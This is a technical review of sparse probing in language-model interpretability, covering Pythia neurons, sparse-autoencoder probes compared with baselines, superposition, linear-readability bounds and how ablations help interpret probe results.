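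### Neurons in the Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues applied k-sparse probing to language models that generate text. They studied more than 100 yes-or-no features in ten groups, including languages, programming languages, parts of speech, LaTeX markup and facts about people. They used seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models are small by 2026 standards, but no later study appears to have repeated the survey on this scale.

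In early layers, many features needed a sparse combination of neurons, each of which also responded to unrelated things, as in the "social security" example. Single neurons sometimes detected a feature almost perfectly on the probing dataset but also responded to many other phrases in ordinary text. The model's weights gave some independent support for superposition in these layers. In simple models of superposition, neurons have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep them inactive unless several inputs are active together. This pattern was much stronger in the first quarter of the Pythia layers than in the rest.

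In middle layers, a probe could often detect a feature of a whole passage, such as its language or the programming language of a file, from a single neuron. For instance, a neuron for Go code distinguished the word "return" in Go from the same word in other programming languages.

To study model size, they used adaptive thresholding from k = 256 down to k = 1. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons for the same performance, but the groups differed:

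- Programming languages and facts about people became more sparsely encoded as models grew.
- Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed.
- For some very simple features of the text, the smallest models had the sparsest encoding.

They propose two opposing causes. A larger model can learn rarer features and give some of them their own neurons, which lowers the k needed. It can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model may have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a large one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet, so a probe for capital letters needs several neurons.

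Every curve that is low at k = 1 and high at k = 5 is ambiguous in a similar way. The feature could be in superposition, or it could be made up of simpler features that each have their own neuron. "Is an athlete" might be the union of neurons for football, basketball and other sports. "Is a living female footballer" might be the combination of "living", "female" and "plays football". A union can be distinguished from superposition because usually only one of its neurons is active for a given person, but looking at which neurons fire together doesn't distinguish a combination from superposition.

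The method found no sparse encoding for some concepts. Probes for false factual statements did poorly at small k and kept improving until about k = 1,024, where they reached 90% accuracy in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these probes detected a diffuse reaction to unexpected words, not a representation of falsehood.

Concepts appeared less sparse in an image classifier. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained probes on a ResNet-18 for snakes and for places where fine detail meets a smooth area. Halfway through training, they set all but the k largest weights to zero, then continued training those k. The sparse probes learned both concepts to some extent but were clearly worse than the full ones. Part of the difference may come from cutting so many weights at once, since a gradual method could have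 kept better coordinates. The second concept also had only 20 test images, so a single image changed the accuracy by five percentage points.

### SAE latents and scarce data

Training an SAE should bring concepts closer to single coordinates, so sparse probes should work best on SAE latents. If a few latents encode the concept, a probe on those latents should also learn from fewer examples. Tsui and colleagues explained their results on proteins this way.

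Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, ranging from grammatical correctness to whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text, took the layer-20 activations at the last token and passed them through public SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or one million latents. They then kept the k latents with the largest mean difference and trained a logistic regression on them with an L1 penalty. They chose k = 16 for probes that are easy to interpret and might overfit less, and k = 128 for performance.

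The competitors used the original activations. They were logistic regression with a squared penalty, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. To avoid picking winners with hindsight, the researchers used a design they call a "quiver of arrows":

1. Tune every method on the training and validation data.
2. For each dataset, select the method with the highest validation AUROC and record its AUROC on the test set.
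3. Do this once with only the ordinary methods available, and once with the SAE probes added.
4. Compare the two test results.

The difference measures what SAE probes would add for someone who already has good alternatives. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

They then made the task harder in ways that might favour a small set of meaningful coordinates. They varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples and the fraction of positive examples from 5% to 95%, but adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting. When they flipped up to half of the training labels, which makes validation data unreliable, they compared a 128-latent probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage. The main results also held for Llama 3.1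 8B.

The evidence is weakest for the smallest training sets. With so few examples, many methods get a perfect validation score, and the procedure broke ties in favour of the SAE probes, so a poor choice could reflect the tie-breaking rule. But that rule matters less with dozens or hundreds of examples, and the SAE probes gave no consistent gain at those sizes either.

The k-curves are also evidence that a handful of latents is not enough. For almost all datasets, performance kept rising as k went from 1 to 512, usually smoothly. A few curves jumped suddenly, as one would expect when the selection reaches an important latent.

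A very small probe did have an advantage in one case, on CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of its labels are doubtful, and the majority label from three language models differed from the original on 25% of a sample. On those disputed sentences, a single-latent probe matched the majority label more often than a 128-latent probe, which matched it more often than logistic regression on the original activations. A classifier with one input has little capacity to learn labelling mistakes. Over all the sentences, however, the three probes had about the same accuracy.

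These results undermine the protein study's general explanation. If a few informative latents were enough to make learning from scarce data easier, at least some advantage should have appeared across 113 datasets. The results don't refute the study itself, which used SAEs specific to one protein family, let its probes use all 4,096 latents, and averaged over every position in the protein.

The averaging may be the more important difference. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's maximum over all tokens in a text, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of a sample of datasets, up from 2.2%. They then gave the baselines a comparable improvement, a probe that learns how much attention to pay to each token:

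score = Σ_t a_t (v·x_t), with a_t = exp(q·x_t) / Σ_u exp(q·x_u).

Here x_t is the activation vector at token t. The probe learns q, which determines the token weights a_t, and v, which reads out the concept. The SAE probes' success rate fell to 8.7%. The protein study's baseline, a ridge regression on plain averages, may have been too weak in the same way.

### Later comparisons

Tillman and Mossing got better results for SAE latents in GPT-4o. They took each latent's maximum over the text, kept the Q latents with the largest mean difference and trained a logistic regression to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers or positive film reviews. These probes generally beat probes on the original activations at the last token, except for film reviews when training data were scarce. They did not compare against a baseline with learned attention over tokens, so it is unclear how much of the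 gain comes from the latents and how much from reading the whole text.

In their k-curve, performance was best with about 1,000 of the SAE's 512,000 latents, which is only 0.2% of them but many more than "a few". This number was roughly the best for every training-set size. If small probes helped mainly by preventing overfitting, the best number should have been lower with less data. However, performance didn't depend strongly on Q, and with the most training data, just ten latents were competitive for harassment.

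With real datasets, we can't tell whether SAE probes fall short because the SAE has lost information or because the labels don't match the model's features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) removes that uncertainty by using artificial activations built from known features. Logistic regression on the activations recovered the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best type of SAE peaked at about 0.88, so the SAE's latents captured these features less accurately than a linear probe did.

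Researchers now routinely use sparse probing to grade SAEs. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes a version of the benchmark with 35 classification tasks, where the score is the accuracy of a probe on the best one, two or five latents. A higher score means the SAE gathers more of a concept into single latents. The score alone doesn't show that the SAE is the best input for a classifier, which requires a comparison with probes on the original activations.

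Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and tried to explain why only some found an advantage for SAE classifiers. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) had reported an advantage on Gemma models over a baseline of last-token activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both Gallifant's team and Kantamneni's examined pooling over tokens, so pooling alone can't account for the disagreement. The choice of baseline clearly matters, but to explain the disagreement fully, both studies would need to use the same model, data, selection method and classifier.

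### The coordinates and the dataset

A k-curve depends on the coordinate system, just as the weights do. Any concept can be captured by one coordinate after a suitable rotation, but usually needs many after a random one. Gurnee and colleagues used random coordinates as a control when probing for compound words in Pythia 1B. They multiplied the neuron activations by a random matrix and compared the 50 best single neurons with the 50 best random combinations, averaging over five such matrices. The neurons predicted better, so this sparsity is specific to the neuron basis.

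For SAE latents, the required k also depends on how the SAE divides a concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two common problems. An SAE can *split* a concept over several narrower latents, so that a probe needs all of them. It can also *absorb* a general concept into specific latents. For example, the latent for "French text" might not activate on French legal documents because a latent for those documents also encodes that the text is French. In both cases, the required k rises even though the model's activations haven't changed.

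The number of neurons a probe needs also depends on the performance measure. For compound words, F1 was close to its maximum with very few neurons, but the logistic loss, which is lower when the margin between the classes is wider, kept falling as the probe gained neurons. The loss followed a power law until it stopped improving at a visible kink. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the number of neurons at the kink may be closer to the true number involved, because a model needs a clear margin to keep interference low.

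Finally, k applies only to the distinction in the dataset. One Pythia neuron identified scientific paper titles with an F1 above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. The negative examples were random tokens, which included too few headings to reveal the mistake. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests a related weakness by withholding some combinations of features from training, and reports that both linear probes and SAEs fail to generalise to them. A test set with the same combinations as the training set would not reveal this failure.

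The number of dimensions a probe seems to need can depend on the examples. A single latent in Gemma 2 9B detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, so k = 1 seemed enough. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 and the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all, which showed that this one coordinate was not enough to detect the concept of a living room across languages.

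## What a sparse probe shows about the model

If a probe can predict a concept from a handful of coordinates, the model may have a localised encoding of it. But many concepts may share those coordinates, or the label may bundle several simpler features. The dataset may also lack examples that the probe would get wrong, and the model may never use the information the probe found. A probe can be equally accurate in all these cases, so telling them apart takes further tests.

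### Neurons that many phrases share

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", which mean something different from their parts. The negative examples contained one of the two words without the other. Many single neurons distinguished a compound word from these examples almost perfectly, but they also responded to unrelated phrases in ordinary text.

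Reading the passages that activate a neuron most, a common way to check it, can give a misleading picture of what it responds to. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to "prime factors" and many other phrases. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who read only those 20 passages would have thought the neuron was specific to German.

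In the "social security" case, three such neurons work together. Suppose each activates at 1 on its own list of phrases and 0 elsewhere, and "social security" is the only phrase on all three lists. Their activations then sum to 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. A hundred neurons form 161,700 triples, so they could encode far more phrases than there are neurons, although phrases whose triples overlap are harder to tell apart. The phrase is localised in the sense that three neurons are enough to detect it. But the neurons aren't specific to it, so switching them off would also affect every other phrase on their lists.

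Word pairs suit this arrangement because only one pair can end at a given token. Imagine 100 features as 100 evenly spaced directions in a plane, one every 3.6 degrees. If feature i is present alone, its own direction gives a score of 1 and its neighbours' directions give cos 3.6° = 0.998. A neuron can still isolate the feature by computing

ReLU(507 × (score − 0.998)),

which is 1 for the feature itself and 0 for all the others. This is why large input weights and strongly negative biases are a sign of superposition. If the two neighbours of feature i are present together, however, their scores on its direction add up to 1.996, and the neuron outputs about 506 even though its feature is absent.

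Gurnee and colleagues call these two problems alternating and simultaneous interference. If two independent features each occur in 1% of inputs, exactly one of them is present about 2% of the time and both are present 0.01% of the time. Simultaneous interference is harder for a network to correct, but it is negligible for rare features and never occurs between mutually exclusive features.

Superposition is a property of the whole layer, so one neuron shared by several features doesn't prove it. Part of the evidence is a counting argument. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and can probably recognise the names of more people than that, too many for one neuron each. Most names also span several tokens, so the model must combine tokens to recognise them.

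The argument also depends on what counts as unrelated. Cammarata holds that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition, and a neuron that Shone and Dunlap found in Llama 3.1 8B shows how that could happen. The neuron contributes to the model's answers to two questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatically written description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John". Probes whose labels describe only the input also miss what a neuron does to the output.

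### Labels made of simpler features

A probe for "is an athlete" may select several neurons that each detect a different sport. Suppose five sports each account for a fifth of the athletes, and each neuron fires only for athletes in its own sport. A probe then reaches an F1 of 0.33 with one neuron, 0.57 with two and 1 with all five. F1 rises with the number of neurons, as it would for a concept in superposition, even though none of these neurons also responds to an unrelated concept.

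The co-occurrence test described earlier, which checks how many of the selected neurons fire on each positive example, distinguishes superposition from a union like this, but not from an intersection such as "living female footballer". Intersections are plausible because Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive.

The precision and recall of each neuron on its own give another clue:

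| What the label corresponds to | Precision of one neuron | Recall of one neuron | Neurons active on a positive example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A union of narrower features | high | low | usually one |
| An intersection of broader features | low | high | all |
| A feature in superposition | low | high | all |
| Part of one broader feature | low | high | the one neuron |

All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, as expected under superposition. But so did a neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that fires on every passive verb. It also fires on neighbouring prepositions and certain past participles, so it seems to detect a somewhat broader grammatical category. The only way to tell the last three rows apart is to look at what the neuron responds to outside the positive examples. In the case of an intersection, the neuron should respond to a set with a simple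 description, such as all living people, while under superposition it should respond to a mixture.

Closer inspection can change even a good description of a neuron. When the researchers averaged each athlete neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most responded to anything about a sport, including athletes' names. The hockey neuron appeared to represent Canada. A probe built from these neurons could classify a stadium as an athlete and miss a Swedish hockey player.

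The co-occurrence test also assumes that all the relevant neurons are in the same layer. Models can build up a feature over several layers, in which case a probe on one layer captures only part of it.

### Datasets that hide mistakes

The neuron for scientific paper titles reached an F1 above 0.95 although titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Both can be true if titles are much more common in the test set than in ordinary text. Suppose titles make up 0.1% of all tokens and section headings 0.2%, and the neuron fires on all of these tokens and no others. A test set with 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 random other tokens contains about two heading tokens, so precision is 99.8% and F1 is 0.999. In ordinary text, two-thirds of the neuron's activations are on headings.

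If π is the fraction of ordinary tokens that are positive, R the recall and F the fraction of negatives on which the neuron fires, the precision in ordinary text is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

With π = 0.001, R = 1 and F = 0.002, the precision is one-third. The rarer the concept, the smaller F has to be to keep the same precision, and a balanced test set with a few thousand examples can't measure a very small F accurately.

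Adding more random negatives improves the estimate of F, but the dataset needs negatives that resemble the concept to show which alternative explanation is right. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the negatives are random tokens, the probe can succeed by detecting people. If they are the names of other people, it can succeed by detecting politics, which would also make it respond to "the Democratic Party". A useful dataset therefore has both kinds of negatives.

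A probe can also succeed by memorising words. To test for this, Antverg and Belinkov used a control task that gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Their Gaussian probe was often more accurate than the linear probe, but it was less selective once it used more than a certain number of neurons. Memorisation helps most with parts of speech, because categories such as pronouns and determiners contain only a few words.

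*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares such errors to a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while it lay in a brain scanner. The standard analysis methods of the time found parts of its brain that predicted the emotional situations, because they didn't correct for the number of places tested. Searching thousands of neurons for the best one carries the same risk.

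According to Méloux and colleagues, probes, SAEs and even causal analyses have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A researcher can test for this problem by repeating the probe on an untrained copy of the model. If k neurons do as well in the untrained copy, their success isn't evidence of anything the model learned. Shuffling the labels isn't a substitute for this test, because even an untrained model passes on which tokens are in the input. A probe can use that information to predict any real label that depends on a few words, but it fails on shuffled labels.

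### Information the model doesn't use

Antverg and Belinkov count a neuron as used for an attribute if modifying it changes only that attribute of the model's prediction. For example, a successful intervention on grammatical number would turn a predicted singular word into the plural of the same word. They modified sets of top-ranked neurons in the two multilingual models and measured the effect for 13 grammatical attributes in nine languages.

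For every combination of language, attribute and layer in multilingual BERT, the top-100 lists from their three rankings shared more neurons than the 1.7 expected by chance. Even so, the model made more use of the neurons ranked highest by mean difference than of those ranked highest by the two probes.

A likely reason is that probe weights are chosen for prediction, and a neuron can help prediction just by cancelling noise. Changing such a neuron may not change the attribute value the model represents. A neuron with a large mean difference, by contrast, varies with the attribute. The comparison isn't entirely neutral, though, because mean differences are larger for neurons with large activations, and modifying those neurons may disturb the model more regardless of what they represent.

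Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A probe fitted to all activations can pick up small differences in the middle of the range that hardly affect the model's output.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons both as detectors and as a way to steer the model. They chose the neurons without training, by looking at what makes each one fire and what it adds to the output. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered the model about as well as trained methods. The coordinates that best predict a concept are therefore not always the ones to change when steering, and a neuron that is only a modest detector may still have a causal role.

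They also examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and concluded that most of them appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. After such training, a model may still hold information that its answers no longer reveal.

### Switching off a French neuron

When Gurnee and colleagues switched off one French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model, loss on French text rose by 8%, while loss on other kinds of text hardly changed. Switching off neurons for Go code and for US patent documents had similarly specific effects. An 8% rise from one neuron in about 12,000 is strong evidence that the model uses that neuron for French.

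Such neurons may resolve ambiguous tokens. The neuron that fires on "return" only in Go code, for example, gives later layers information about what is likely to follow the word.

The 6.9-billion-parameter model has about 44 times as many neurons as the smaller model, and its 0.2% effect is 40 times smaller. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the results are consistent with larger models spreading the prediction of French over more neurons. This would agree with inneratom-ai's finding that larger models need more neurons per token.

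The model may also have backup neurons. If a later layer responds to whichever of two neurons is more active, removing either one has no effect as long as the other carries the same signal, but removing both has a large effect. A k-sparse probe won't list the second neuron, because it adds nothing to the first one's prediction. To find backups, one can delete the best neuron from the data, fit a new probe, and repeat until the accuracy falls to that of random neurons. Switching off all the neurons found this way then shows how much the model depends on them. If the combined effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the neurons were backups for one another.

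Researchers can also estimate a neuron's direct effect on each output token without an ablation, by multiplying the neuron's output weights by the matrix that produces the logits. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that always fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raise the probability of most capitalised tokens, especially words such as "Finally" and "However", and lower that of most lower-case ones. The exceptions include "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help to write web addresses, where a full stop doesn't end a sentence. A probe for sentence endings would not have revealed that second use. The calculation leaves out any effect that passes through later layers, so a neuron with a small direct effect may still be important.

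### Facts that depend on many neurons

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They tested this by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so one could still see how the model arrived at its answer. This suggests that an encoding can be both distributed and interpretable.

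When many neurons each contribute a little to an answer, no single neuron can seem to matter. Suppose the right answer's logit is 6 higher than the next highest, and 30 neurons each contribute 0.2 to this gap. Switching off any one of them leaves a gap of 5.8, so the answer stays the same. If we recorded only whether the answer changed, we would conclude that none of them matters. Measuring the change in the logits would show that all 30 contribute.

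Some multi-step answers have localised parts. Arora and colleagues studied questions that require a model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons that carried individual steps, such as city to state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons. Whether such a fact counts as localised depends on whether the label describes one step or the whole answer.

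### Evenly spread weights

Evenly spread weights do not by themselves show that an encoding is distributed, either. Weights can look evenly spread because the probe had too few examples, because many coordinates hold copies of one signal, or because the concept lies along a single axis of a different coordinate system. If the coordinates hold copies, each one is sufficient alone, which is the opposite of a distributed encoding.

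Features can also be more or less distributed. Gurnee and colleagues call a feature distributed if it doesn't correspond to a single neuron, whether it is a sparse combination of two to five neurons or a dense one of 10 to 20% of the layer or more. A feature spread over five of 10,000 neurons still gives a very high top-5% share in a well-trained probe on comparable coordinates, so a high share doesn't show whether the feature is encoded in one neuron or a small group.

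Spread-out weights do not imply superposition. A layer can have exactly as many features as dimensions, with every feature at an angle to the axes. Each probe then has many non-zero weights, although no two features need to interfere.

Superposition can also occur when a probe's weights are concentrated. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, for a total of 200 features. The two kinds of text are mutually exclusive, and the model can distinguish them using information elsewhere in its activations. A probe trained only on Python files would need only one neuron for each feature. On a mixture of code and novels, it would also need a second coordinate that indicates the kind of text.

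### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Probing studies often treat two claims as one. *Linear representation* means that each feature adds its own direction to the activations:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ its direction. *Linear accessibility* means that for every feature there is a probe bᵢ whose score bᵢ·x is close to zᵢ. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, prove that the second claim is much more demanding than the first.

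A two-dimensional example shows how the directions aᵢ and bᵢ can differ. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activations and "happy" adds (1, 1). The probe (0, 1) reads "happy" perfectly and is unaffected by "cat", while the probe (1, −1) does the reverse.

The model writes "happy" to both coordinates, but a probe needs only the second to read it perfectly. Setting that coordinate to zero doesn't remove the concept cleanly. In a happy text without cats, it changes the activations from (1, 1) to (1, 0), which is exactly how the model represents a cat. The model writes "cat" to only the first coordinate, but a probe needs both to read it.

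Garg and colleagues show that this separation can be extreme. Their construction starts from nearly perpendicular directions cᵢ and sets

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*,

where a* and b* are two further directions that are nearly perpendicular to everything else and to each other. With λ = 3, the cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its own probe is only about 0.1, while the directions of any two different features have a similarity of about 0.9. Every feature is still linearly readable. What matters is that each probe is nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' directions.

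The construction needs long vectors. If all the directions and probes have length 1 and the readout is nearly exact, a feature and its probe must point in almost the same direction, and different features must be nearly perpendicular. Real models may be closer to this case, but a probe's accuracy alone can't show that they are.

### How many dimensions linear reading needs

Suppose at most k of m features are active at once. The score of probe i is

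bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j(bᵢ·a_j),

and the second term is interference. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions d are necessary to keep the error of every probe below a fixed ε for every allowed combination of features. Up to constant factors, the answers are:

| Method of reading | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|
| Any method, including nonlinear ones | k log(m/k) is enough |
| Linear probes, lower bound | (k²/log k) log(m/k) |
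| Linear probes, upper bound | k² log m |

The upper bound comes from limiting the interference from each feature. The total from k features stays below ε if each contributes less than ε/k. A space of d dimensions has room for m random directions whose dot products all stay below μ if d is about log(m)/μ². Setting μ = ε/k gives d of about k² log(m)/ε².

The proof of the lower bound uses the m × m matrix of all the dot products bᵢ·a_j, whose rank can't exceed d. A matrix with ones on its diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank, so if d is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes noticeably. A theorem about graphs then implies that some probe has at least 2k interfering features. At least k of those push the probe's score in the same direction, and an input that contains those k features makes the probe fail.

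The lower bound also applies to yes-or-no features and to classifiers that only have to put the score on the right side of a threshold. Adding a constant and an increasing activation function, as logistic regression does, doesn't lower the bound. But the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so linear accessibility is compatible with a lot of superposition.

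*Stop Probing, Start Coding* puts numbers into these formulas. With a million features and 100 active at once, nonlinear reading takes about 920 dimensions and linear reading about 20,000. A typical transformer with 4,096 dimensions falls between the two. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates because the formulas leave out constant factors.

Suppose a million features have random directions of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, and 100 random ones are active with strength 1. Interference then has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096) = 0.16, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 makes errors on only about 0.07% of inputs and looks nearly perfect on a balanced test set.

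But each feature is active on only one input in 10,000, so false alarms outnumber correct detections by about seven to one in ordinary data. Raising the threshold to 0.75 largely fixes this, giving 99% precision and about 95% recall. If the 100 active features are instead the ones that interfere most with the probe, their total interference is about 6, which is too large for any useful threshold to pick out a signal of 1. So whether linear probes work at a given width depends heavily on which features occur together.

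The probe in this example has a random direction, so its top-5% share is about 28% even though it reads a single feature. The "social security" neurons are also in superposition, but a probe needs only three weights to read them. Superposition alone doesn't predict how concentrated a probe's weights will be.

### Probes on new combinations of features

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests probes on combinations of features that were missing from their training data. For example, the training data might contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never features 1 and 3 together.

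A probe can fail on a combination of features missing from its training data. Suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, so the sums of the three possible pairs form an equilateral triangle. If a probe for feature 1 learns from the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), the natural boundary is the line halfway between those two points, which passes through the third. The probe classifies its training data perfectly but can't classify the pair (1, 3), even though a different line would have classified all three pairs correctly. With many features in few dimensions, there may be no linear boundary that works, because a boundary that is straight in terms of the features can become curved in the activations.

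The paper's alternative to SAEs is sparse coding, which runs a separate search on each input for the smallest set of feature directions that explains it. Given the true directions in artificial data, sparse coding recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale tested, including when they appeared in new combinations. SAEs failed mainly because they had learned the wrong directions. Running the better search with an SAE's directions didn't close the gap.

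The worst failures come from artificial data with heavy superposition. In real models, ordinary probes are still hard to beat on standard tasks. On Pythia 70M, sparse coding with learned directions was the only method trained without labels that beat a probe on the original activations. On Gemma 2 2B, the same method outperformed TopK SAEs on all eight datasets.

New combinations test a sparse probe harder than new examples do. If performance drops on the new combinations, the k-curve measured the sparsity of a rule for that dataset, and the concept may need more coordinates or a nonlinear readout.

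### Patterns of evidence and their possible explanations

In the table, "high" means the top-5% share is above its Gaussian and shuffled-label baselines. Ablation means switching off the selected coordinates and comparing the effect with that of switching off random ones. Each row assumes the probe was tested on new data.

| Top-5% share | k-curve | Ablation | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
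| High | One coordinate is enough, and random ones do much worse | Large effect, only on the concept | A localised encoding of the concept, or of a feature that always accompanies it in the data |
| High | One coordinate is enough, and random ones do much worse | Little effect | Information the model doesn't use, backup coordinates, or a small contribution among many |
| High | Several coordinates are needed | Each one affects a different subset of positive examples | A union of narrower features |
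| High | Several coordinates are needed | Each one also affects many other inputs | Superposition, or an intersection of broader features |
| High | Accuracy stays low at every k | Little effect on the concept | Unequal scales, noise cancellation, or a concept that needs a nonlinear readout |
| Near baseline | Almost any single coordinate is enough | Large effect only when all are removed | Redundant copies of one signal |
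| Near baseline | Rises slowly, and selected coordinates barely beat random ones | Effect grows steadily as more are removed | A distributed encoding, or a localised one along different axes |
| Near baseline | Selected coordinates do well at small k | Large effect from those few | A localised encoding hidden by noisy weights or unequal scales |
| Near baseline | Accuracy stays low at every k | Little effect | Too little data, a concept the model doesn't represent, or one that linear probes can't read |
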